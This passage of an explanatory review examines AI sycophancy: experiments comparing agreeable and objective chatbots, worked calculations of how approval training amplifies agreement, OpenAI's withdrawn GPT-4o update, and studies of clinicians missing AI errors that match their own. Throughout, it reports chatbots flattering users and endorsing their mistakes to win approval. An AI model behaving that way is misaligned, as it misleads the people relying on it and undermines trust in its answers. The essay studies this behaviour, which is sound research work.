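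Participants gave the worst ratings to the objective version, which best resisted pressure, perhaps partly because it left them less sure of themselves. They lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9 per cent of discussions with it and 3.6 per cent with the baseline, although the evidence for an overall difference between the four versions was borderline.

However, neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the baseline for respect, satisfaction or trust, and the baseline had the highest average for satisfaction and trust. Instructing the model to agree with almost anything also badly reduced its accuracy under pressure. Perhaps people stop rewarding agreement beyond a certain point. Naveed and Fain point out that in other research, too, greater agreement has not always led to greater trust. But the baseline was already quite agreeable. On one benchmark, where 50 per cent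 would be neutral, its answers matched the user's stated view 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent for the objective version. Average ratings were also well above 4 out of 5, which left little room for higher scores.

The second study involved 198 other people, who wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from one version of the chatbot and revised the draft themselves. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, while those who used the soft-sycophantic version added about 7. But the final emails didn't differ significantly in quality between the four groups when graded by another AI model that wasn't told which version had helped. The emails may have been too easy to show a benefit from a more critical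 assistant, since 64 per cent of participants described their English writing as advanced.

### Talking about a relationship problem

Hall and Hart (2026) compared validating and challenging chatbots in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose AI that agrees"), reports that 438 participants each picked a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

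People who talked to the validating chatbot found it more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on enjoyment and on how hard people thought.

This fits Naveed and Fain's results well. In both experiments, people responded about the same way to a model without special instructions as to one set up to please, and they liked the chatbot less when it challenged them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026) reports a similar result for advice on personal conflicts, where sycophantic answers made people more eager to keep using the model.

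Hall and Hart's participants had only one conversation, on one kind of problem. Lee also points out that people can feel they have learned something, and write more about it, without making a better decision. The challenging chatbot might have made people think harder without improving their relationships.

### Agreement, warmth and gentle wording

A chatbot that agrees with people is usually also warm and tactful. People who rate it highly may be rewarding any of these qualities, and most of these experiments can't separate their effects. Naveed and Fain say their own work has this problem. Their instructions told the objective version to be direct, skip unnecessary praise, keep its answers short and point out flaws unprompted, while the hard-sycophantic version was told to be warm, validating and supportive. A participant who gave the objective version a low mark for respect might have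 objected to its conclusions or to its manner.

The participants also could not choose a wrong answer over a right one, because the policy questions have no agreed answer and the accuracy figures come from benchmark tests without human users. Naveed and Fain therefore don't claim that people knowingly preferred inaccurate answers.

Some of the preference for agreeable answers in the training data could also be a preference for politely worded disagreement, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues' scale counts a soft challenge as more agreeable than a strong one, even though both disagree with the user.

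*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating these things. It studies social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image, and measures three forms of it in preferred and rejected answers: validating the user's feelings or point of view, avoiding clear guidance, and accepting the user's assumptions without questioning them. The data were pairs of answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets, and 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

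| Behaviour | Advice, preferred | Advice, rejected | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 38 | 33 | 5 | 4 |
| Is indirect | 58 | 54 | 47 | 41 |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | 18 | 19 | 55 | 55 |

The figures are percentages of answers. Cheng and colleagues found that preferred answers were significantly more validating and more indirect in both sets, though the differences were small. Preferred answers were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions, which is the closest of the three behaviours to sycophantic agreement. If someone asks how to get through to a selfish brother, for example, an answer that sympathises is slightly more likely to be preferred, but an answer that assumes the brother is selfish is not.

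Other experiments also suggest that a chatbot's manner alone can win people's approval. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme. In the third experiment, the effect on attitudes came mainly from the one-sided facts that the chatbots presented, while people's enjoyment came from being validated. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports on a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

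If people mainly reward a kind manner, a developer could satisfy them without false agreement, for example with a model that gently tells the driver his battery is probably fine. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and agreement can vary separately inside a model, which suggests that this is technically possible. It may be harder in conversation, since even a kind correction tells someone that they are wrong. The Chatbot Arena figures for invalid moral claims also don't rule out that some people want agreement itself, at least about their own conduct.

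### Liking an answer and missing its error

Even a clear preference for wrong answers that agree with people's beliefs wouldn't show that people had failed to check them. Suppose two drivers suspect the battery when the alternator is at fault, and both choose an answer that blames the battery over one that blames the alternator. Someone then asks each of them to bet on the cause. The first driver bets on the battery because he missed the error, which fits the argument. The second bets on the alternator because she could see that the other answer was probably right, but she had marked it down for sounding condescending.

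Raters might choose an answer that agrees with them because they think it is accurate, or because they like being agreed with. The reward model is trained on the same choice either way. Asking raters to put accuracy first could change the choices of those who like agreement, but those who were mistaken already believe they chose the accurate answer.

The studies in which people talk to a chatbot mostly measure how much people like it. Naveed and Fain's participants discussed policy questions with no agreed right answer, so their low ratings for the objective version can't come from a failure to spot mistakes. In Hall and Hart's study, each participant used only one chatbot. One group reported more enjoyment and another reported more learning, but the results don't show anyone choosing a chatbot they knew was less useful. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers provide the best evidence that people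 miss errors, though they were judging a stranger's belief rather than their own.

To separate the two, an experimenter would have to record people's beliefs, some right and some wrong, before showing them any answers. Each person would then see agreeing and disagreeing answers, each in a warm and a blunt version, and say which they liked better and, separately, which they thought was correct. None of these studies did all of this. If people liked false agreement only when they also thought it was correct, lighter checking would be a good explanation. If they often liked it even though they knew it was wrong, the second step of the argument would still be true, but lighter checking wouldn't be the reason. The errors also wouldn't be hidden in the way described in the argument, because a driver who knows she picked the nicer answer can still have the alternator tested.

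## How does training turn approval into a habit of agreeing?

In the datasets of human choices, raters preferred the more agreeable answer at most about 59 per cent of the time overall. A chatbot can end up agreeing far more consistently than that, because training turns raters' choices into scores and pushes the model towards answers that score well, rather than copying the choices in proportion.

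### From choices to scores

The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score, *r*(*x*, *y*). The Bradley–Terry formula, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use in their analysis of approval training, connects the scores of two answers, A and B, to the chance that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)).

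If the two scores are equal, raters should choose each answer half the time. If A scores 1 point higher than B, they should choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change these percentages.

The developer adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Suppose that one kind of answer wins a share *p* of its comparisons with another kind, and that the reward model gives it a lead of *d*. The average log-probability of the choices is then

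*p* ln σ(*d*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − σ(*d*)).

Its slope with respect to *d* is *p* − σ(*d*), so the best fit is where σ(*d*) = *p*, or

*d* = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)].

An answer that wins 59 per cent of comparisons gets a lead of about 0.36.

Now suppose that every user states a belief along with their question, and that users are right 80 per cent of the time. Raters always compare an answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. When the user is right, raters choose the correct answer, which is the one that agrees. When the user is wrong, raters notice the mistake and choose the correction 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise choose the answer that repeats the mistake. Agreement wins 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 94 per cent of comparisons. If the reward model scores answers only by whether they agree, it scores agreeing answers higher by ln(0.94 / 0.06), or about 2.75.

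More careful raters help less than one might expect. If they notice 90 per cent of users' mistakes, agreement still wins 82 per cent of comparisons, with a lead of about 1.52. Even perfect raters would choose the agreeing answer 80 per cent of the time, because it is the better answer that often.

When raters notice only 30 per cent of mistakes, the rule "prefer the answer that agrees" predicts 94 per cent of their choices, while "prefer the correct answer" predicts only 86 per cent. If they notice 90 per cent of mistakes, the correctness rule predicts 98 per cent of choices and the agreement rule 82 per cent. But a reward model can use the correctness rule only if it can tell which answer is correct, whereas it can usually detect agreement from the wording.

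If a user is right on 80 questions out of 100, a chatbot that always agrees with them is also right on 80, which may look respectable as an average. Its 20 errors all repeat the user's own mistaken beliefs.

### From scores to a habit

The developer next trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its starting point, where it might find odd text that happens to score well. In the standard formulation, training looks for the model π that maximises

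E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the starting model, π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the new model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and E is the average over the new model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)] over those same answers, and it measures how far the new model has moved. A larger β makes the penalty weaker and the pressure to score well stronger. The solution is

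π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If all agreeing answers have the same lead *d* over all disagreeing ones, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(β*d*).

Suppose the starting model agrees with 20 per cent of users' mistakes and β is 1. The table compares a reward model that scores agreement higher by the same amount in every case with one that detects when the user is wrong and scores those cases separately.

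| Mistakes raters notice | Reward model | Lead for agreeing with a mistake | Mistakes the trained model agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Same lead everywhere | 2.75 | 80% |
| 30% | Scores mistakes separately | 0.85 | 37% |
| 90% | Same lead everywhere | 1.52 | 53% |
| 90% | Scores mistakes separately | −2.20 | 3% |

When raters are attentive, the more discerning reward model nearly eliminates false agreement, while the crude one more than doubles it. Even the more discerning model makes the chatbot worse when raters are inattentive, because those raters usually chose the mistaken response.

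The chatbot can learn the finer rule, "agree when the user is right", only if raters catch more than half of users' mistakes and the reward model knows enough to recognise similar mistakes in new questions. Raters who check agreeable claims lightly will catch fewer mistakes. More examples of mistaken users would help the reward model recognise them. If users were wrong half the time and raters noticed 90 per cent of their mistakes, agreement would win only 55 per cent of comparisons, so a reward model would gain little from the coarse rule of always agreeing.

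The strength of the training matters too. With β at 0.5, the first row of the table would end at 50 per cent instead of 80. The starting point also matters. A model that initially agreed with 0.1 per cent of mistakes would agree with only about 1.5 per cent after the training used in the table. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given difference in rewards, a model that is already confident of the right answer, whatever the user thinks, can become only slightly more sycophantic.

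They also show that strong optimisation can reverse the effect of weak optimisation. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while 99 per cent of agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 1 per cent, which are unusually persuasive, score 10. Corrections score higher on average. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, weak training (β = 0.1) lowers this to 48 per cent, but strong training (β = 1) raises it to 99 per cent, because the model learns to produce the few persuasive answers. Sharma and colleagues searched for such answers in their experiment with 4,096 candidate answers per misconception. Approval training can also make errors harder to spot even when the model doesn't agree with the user, for example by rewarding answers that merely sound well supported.

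### Yes men and slanted newspapers

The economist Canice Prendergast described the same problem in firms in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). He considered a manager who can't directly check a subordinate's work, but can compare his report with her own impression and pay him more when they match. Since her impression is partly accurate, this rewards careful work. But if the subordinate has some idea of what she thinks, he can also earn more by shading his report towards it. Stronger incentives then make him work harder but report less honestly, so a firm may do better to weaken them. This can happen even if the manager doesn't enjoy flattery, because, like the rater in the worked example, she has no better standard than her own opinion.

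Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro applied similar reasoning to the news in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, rational readers who are unsure how good a newspaper is think better of it when its reports fit what they already believe. Suppose a reader is 80 per cent sure that a factory is polluting a river, and thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be always right or to be right only half the time, by chance. If it reports pollution, she should raise her estimate that it is always right from 50 to about 62 per cent. If it reports that the river is clean, she should lower that estimate to about 29 per cent. A newspaper that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to report pollution even when its reporters found none.

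In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, newspapers slant their reporting less when readers get independent evidence of what happened. Anyone can check a weather forecast the next day, so a forecaster gains little by predicting the sunshine that people expect. A chatbot's raters usually make their choice within minutes and never find out whether the alternator was to blame. The comparison isn't exact, because Prendergast's subordinate and Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper know what their audience believes and deliberately adjust to it. Training can reinforce agreeable answers even if the chatbot has no such strategy.

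### What real reward models favour

These calculations show what could happen with a given set of raters. To see which answers existing reward models score higher, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and either added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user dispute the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models.

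On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they chose from more answers, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less often on the rest. The chatbot was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning on human feedback than before it.

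These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so they don't seem to have learned simply to "always agree". But they favoured false agreement often enough for further training to do harm. The researchers told a model which side to take when writing the answers to be scored, so the figures may differ for answers a chatbot gives unprompted.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, because they hold any misconceptions the prompts contain. They didn't test this, but the Chatbot Arena figures for invalid moral claims are consistent with it.

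### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

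Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released it. A company that trains several versions of a model and releases the one people like best is selecting for approval a second time, even if it never trains on those people's ratings.

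This is the best-known case of approval training going wrong in a widely used product, and the account comes from OpenAI, which had the data. It is still weak evidence for some parts of the argument. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. The company didn't report the effect of removing each change separately. Most of the behaviour it described was flattery and emotional validation, and users who press thumbs-up for a compliment haven't necessarily missed an error.

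### Agreement before preference training

If approval training were the main cause of sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic before it. Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to users' requests. Preference training usually comes next and uses pairs of better and worse answers.

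In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models prompts in which a user describes their background and views and then asks a question about politics, philosophy or AI research. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as showing that large models already tended to agree with the user after pretraining, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. Jerry Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's large pretrained PaLM models, and instruction tuning increased it. But OpenAI's pretrained models showed little or no sycophancy when a blogger called nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on them.

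One explanation is that models learn to agree by imitating human text, even if nobody rewards agreement. When somebody states an opinion in a document, the next few paragraphs are often by the same person or by somebody who shares it, so a model that predicts the continuation well will tend to agree.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three small open models through training. The table gives the models' sycophancy scores as percentages. In the pressure test, a simulated user disputes correct answers. In the opinion test, a score of 50 per cent would be neutral. The social test covers behaviour such as validating the user and accepting their assumptions.

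| Test | Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| Pressure | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Pressure | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
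| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase on the opinion test, from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent in OLMo 3, came in a further stage that rewards answers a computer can verify. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes mainly from pretraining and instruction tuning, and that developers' choice of training data may matter more than users' preferences.

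Approval could still have influenced training indirectly. Many of the example answers for instruction tuning came from leading chatbots, which had been through preference training themselves, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A model that imitates a sycophantic chatbot can pick up its habits without being trained on human ratings. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models that Perez and colleagues tested in 2022 learned from text written before ChatGPT existed, when there was little chatbot writing to imitate.

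A larger problem with using these results against the argument is that the argument concerns human approval. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe the source of the preference data for two of the three models. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers simply treated an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from its much smaller relative, Qwen3-0.6B. For most of the rest, and for all of Tülu 3's pairs, a GPT model judged the answers. So people with ordinary misconceptions weren't choosing the answers, and a small effect from this kind of preference training is little evidence of what their choices would do.

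Blank and colleagues also found that preference training can produce sycophancy even when the data don't favour agreement. They asked factual questions that OLMo 3 answered correctly, then had a user object in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time after instruction tuning and 32 per cent after preference training. Yet the preferred and rejected answers in the training data agreed with users about equally often. In pairs where only one answer endorsed a premise, that answer was preferred 87.3 per cent of the time when the premise was true and 10.6 per cent when it was false, which is close to what a developer would want.

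The sycophancy seems to have come from the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and OLMo 3 picked up this tendency when it was trained to write more like the larger model and less like the smaller one. Training on only the answer pairs from these two models produced a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible didn't help, because the pattern was spread across the whole dataset.

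Yang and colleagues found a much smaller rise in how often OLMo 3 gave way under pressure, from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent. Their simulated user followed a simple objection with justifications and citations, which already made the instruction-tuned model give way most of the time. Blank and colleagues used milder objections, which left more room for an increase.

Differences like this partly explain the wider disagreement about where sycophancy begins. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. When a question included a wrong suggestion, even pretrained models moved towards it, and they moved further when it came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. But when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most pretrained models usually kept their answer, while every later version gave it up more often. In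 the Tülu 3 family, models gave up their answers most often after instruction tuning, and less often after preference training.

Pretraining therefore seems to contribute more to agreement from the start, the harder case for content vigilance, than to backing down. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 lineages, each from a pretrained model to a released one, using moral judgements instead of factual questions. In most lineages, they found signs of both behaviours before the later stages of training. OLMo 3, for instance, became much more likely to yield to a user's opinion late in pretraining, when its developers added examples of instructions and answers.

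Later training sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the average amount of yielding, but it affected much more clearly which questions a model yielded on. Models built from the same pretrained version yielded on different questions, and each model's own preference training predicted the pattern well. This matters for the claim that errors fall where users look least, because a model might get its general readiness to agree from human text and still learn from preferences when to agree. Nobody has tested whether models trained on human choices agree most with the misconceptions their raters shared.

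### The user's opinion as evidence

A model may also agree because it treats what the user says as evidence. If someone says they think a battery is flat, that is some reason to believe it, and a model that ignored what people told it would be of little use. On this account, a sycophantic model gives the user's word too much weight.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a model's reasonable response to an opinion from any extra response it gives because the opinion is the user's. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. They asked again after saying that a named third party expected the outcome, and again after saying that the user did. Any shift beyond the one seen with the third party is due to the user holding the opinion.

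Every model tested shifted more toward the user's opinion than toward a third party's, but the size of the difference varied greatly. For GPT-4o-mini, the average effect of the third party's opinion was equivalent to raising a probability of 50 per cent to 58 per cent, and the user's opinion raised it to 60, so most of the shift would have happened whoever held the view. For a small Llama model, the third party's opinion lowered the probability to 48 per cent, while the user's raised it to 63. The comparison may understate the user's influence, because mentioning only one outside opinion can hint that the user shares it.

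Atwell and colleagues also used each model's own probability estimates to calculate how much the other evidence should have changed its estimate. If a model had already overreacted to that evidence, the user's opinion usually made its error worse. If it had underreacted, agreeing with the user generally brought it closer to the right figure, though for the wrong reason. But the calculation gives no weight to the user's opinion, so it can't show how much a sensible model should defer to a user who might know something.

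Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, make the strongest case that deference to users is part of a more general habit. They gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions and added a claim that supported a plausible wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but even more often when it came from an expert or a reference work. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that switched answers sided with the source more often than with the user.

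The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. In another test, half of the suggested answers were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of suggestions from users and 27 per cent from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 deferred less to users, but it also accepted much less good information.

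Something similar happened in two smaller models. From the billions of weights in each model (the numbers that training adjusts), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad picked 1,000 that seemed to support sycophancy and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers searched separately for weights that supported learning from those sources, about a third were the same ones. Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 per cent, so the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights but not all.

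The paper calls this kind of sycophancy "a lapse in epistemic vigilance" by the model. If this is right, a false belief can pass two weak checks in one conversation. The model too readily accepts what the driver says about his battery, and the driver then accepts the model's answer because it matches what he said.

This account competes with the idea that a chatbot is trying to win the user's approval as it answers, but it fits more easily with the argument about training. A habit that approval reinforced could persist even when only a grader will see the answer. Pretraining could teach a model to take account of what people say, and raters who missed their own mistakes could then teach it to give users' views too much weight. Imitation alone could also have this effect, and the tests on finished models can't distinguish between the two explanations.

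## Do users miss AI errors that confirm their own view more than other AI errors?

Suppose a driver with a failing alternator already believes that her battery has worn out. If a chatbot also blames the battery, she might accept its answer without the thought she would give to an equally wrong answer, such as the starter motor. If people check AI claims against their existing beliefs, she should be more likely to catch the error about the starter motor. In the best data available, clinicians reached the right diagnosis in 13 per cent of cases where they had already made the same mistake as the AI, and in 56 per cent of cases where only the AI was wrong. It is less clear how much of this gap comes from the AI's agreement, because people are bad at finding their own mistakes even when nobody agrees with them.

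### The ideal experiment

An experimenter would ask people a question, record their answers, and randomly assign each person to see an AI answer that matched theirs, one that differed, or none. Everyone could then answer again. Some first answers would be right and others wrong, which gives six situations to compare.

| First answer | AI gives the same answer | AI gives a different answer | No AI |
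|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Does the person catch the shared error? | Does the person accept a correction? | Does the person find the mistake alone? |
| Right | Does the person keep the right answer? | Does the person catch the AI's error? | Does the person keep the right answer? |

The most important comparison is with how often people correct their mistakes on a second look without AI. Suppose they correct 15 per cent alone, but only 5 per cent after an AI has agreed with them. Then the AI's agreement makes mistakes harder to catch. If they correct 5 per cent either way, they still miss nearly all the errors they share with the AI, but they would miss as many without it.

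The random draw matters because a real AI tends to make the same mistakes as people on questions that are hard for both. If a question has at least three possible answers, the AI can also be wrong in a different way from the person, as when it blames the starter motor and the driver blames the battery. Comparing these errors with shared ones is the fairest test, since the person and the AI are both wrong in either case and only the agreement changes. None of the studies so far has done all of this, but several have done part of it.

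### When a doctor and an AI make the same mistake

Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied 11 physicians who made 330 decisions about recurrent ear infections in children. They first decided alone, then saw an AI's advice, then an explanation of it, and could change their diagnosis each time. Rosenbacke set the AI to be wrong 40 per cent of the time. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the physicians changed their minds. These false confirmations made up two-thirds of all errors.

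The physicians also thought aloud as they worked. When the AI contradicted them, they tried hard to understand why, but when it confirmed a wrong diagnosis, they overlooked the possibility that it was mistaken. Virtually none tried to understand its explanation in those cases, even if it didn't match their own reasoning. This is the most direct sign that people scrutinise an AI less when it agrees with them, although it comes from only 11 people. The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence because it depends on how often the AI and the physicians were wrong. The physicians had only a list of risk factors, so they probably made more mistakes than they would in a clinic.

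Chanda and colleagues collected a much larger dataset by asking 109 clinicians whether images of skin lesions showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The clinicians judged the same images without AI, with an AI's advice, and with advice plus explanations, with at least two weeks between rounds. Rosenbacke and two co-authors reanalysed the results, and Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) responded in *Reply to*, which gives the full counts for advice with explanations.

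| First diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Cases | Clinician changed diagnosis | Clinician ended up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 853 | 58 (7%) | 795 (93%) |
| Right | Wrong | 146 | 64 (44%) | 82 (56%) |
| Wrong | Right | 359 | 199 (55%) | 199 (55%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 19 (13%) | 19 (13%) |

There were only two possible diagnoses, so whenever the clinician and the AI were both wrong, they had made the same mistake. Even the 15 best clinicians corrected only 1 of their 13 shared errors, and the 20 weakest corrected 4 of 41. An earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, found a stronger pattern. The dermatologists kept 99 per cent of their wrong diagnoses when the AI agreed with them, but changed 46 per cent when it gave the correct diagnosis.

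When the AI agrees with them, clinicians might miss its errors because they can no longer tell good advice from bad, or because they are readier to accept advice of either kind. The melanoma counts support the second explanation. If rejecting a wrong AI diagnosis counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, discrimination (*d′*) was about 0.3 whether the AI agreed or disagreed with the clinician. But response bias (*c*), where a higher value means more readiness to accept the advice, was about 1.3 when the AI agreed and close to 0 when it disagreed. So the clinicians were poor at judging the advice either way, perhaps because they had already used most of what they knew in making their first diagnosis, but they accepted it much more readily when it matched that diagnosis. These figures are rough because they pool everyone's decisions, but they resemble what Pfänder and Altay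 found for political news.

The clinicians' trust in the advice, which they rated for each case on a scale from 1 to 10, had a similar effect. Rosenbacke found that when the rating was above 8, clinicians changed only 2.3 per cent of the wrong diagnoses that the AI shared and 0.6 per cent of the right ones. When it was below 4, they changed 50 per cent of the wrong ones and 40.5 per cent of the right ones. Clinicians who distrusted the advice changed their diagnoses far more often, but they weren't much better at choosing which ones to change. The cases with low trust were also harder, which may explain some of the difference.

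On average, it made sense for the clinicians to trust an AI that agreed with them. The AI had reached its diagnosis without knowing theirs, so its agreement was useful evidence, and when the two agreed, they were right 85 per cent of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 89 per cent, and they would have shared about 100 mistakes instead of 150. They presumably shared more because some lesions are misleading for both. A sycophantic chatbot's agreement is much weaker evidence, and doctors might be more careful with a chatbot that they know tends to agree, so these results may not carry over completely.

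### How many mistakes would people find alone?

The 13 and 56 per cent figures measure different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that agreement hides errors. When the AI gets a case wrong, a clinician whose first diagnosis was right only has to keep it, while one who made the same mistake as the AI has to discover it, usually on a harder lesion and with no new information that points to the right answer.

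People often fail to correct their own mistakes even without AI. In Trouche and colleagues' second experiment, the people who later missed the switch had changed only 20 per cent of their wrong answers to logic puzzles when they had to justify them. Puzzles are too different from skin lesions to compare this directly with the 13 per cent. But if clinicians who looked again without the AI would also have corrected 20 per cent of the mistakes they shared with it, the AI's agreement would explain only about 7 points of the 43-point gap.

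The clinicians in Chanda and colleagues' study never took a second look without AI, so the real figure is unknown. The two looks were also two weeks apart, and people who see the same image again may give a different answer for no particular reason. That could explain some of the 19 mistakes the clinicians corrected and some of the 58 correct diagnoses they abandoned even though the AI agreed.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* shows why studies of AI errors need to measure how often people make the same errors without AI. Radiologists looked for lung cancer on chest X-rays, including eight without cancer that the AI wrongly called abnormal. When they saw the AI's results, the radiologists also called these eight abnormal between 80.5 and 86.0 per cent of the time, depending on how the experimenters presented the results. Without AI, they did so 51.4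 per cent of the time. The wrong advice therefore raised the error rate considerably, but well over half of the errors would probably have happened anyway.

### Advice close to an expert's own estimate

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had a ten-second timer for half of the images.

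The expert's final estimate tended to be closer to the AI's when their first estimate had been close to it too. But this would happen even if the expert always gave the AI the same weight. For example, an expert who always moves 40 per cent of the way towards the AI's figure would end up 6 points away after starting 10 points away, and 24 points away after starting 40 points away. To account for this, Rosbach and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much weight the experts gave to their own first estimate and to the AI's.

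| AI's estimate compared with the expert's flawed first estimate | Cases | Weight on expert's first estimate | Weight on AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points | 78 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| More than 15 points away | 139 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The researchers conclude that experts give more weight to an AI that confirms a flawed judgement. However, the two groups of cases differ in more than the distance between the estimates. When the estimates were close, the researchers included only cases where the AI was wrong by more than 5 points and the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. They didn't apply these conditions when the estimates were far apart, so that group can include cases where the AI was right. The weight of 0.43 therefore doesn't measure how experts treat AI errors that conflict with their own view.

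The weights are also hard to measure when the two estimates are close together. If an expert first says 40 per cent and the AI says 44, a final answer of 42 suggests equal weights, while 43 suggests that the AI got three-quarters of the weight. The expert could easily move one point just by looking at the image again. If the AI says 80, moving the final answer from 60 to 61 barely changes the weights.

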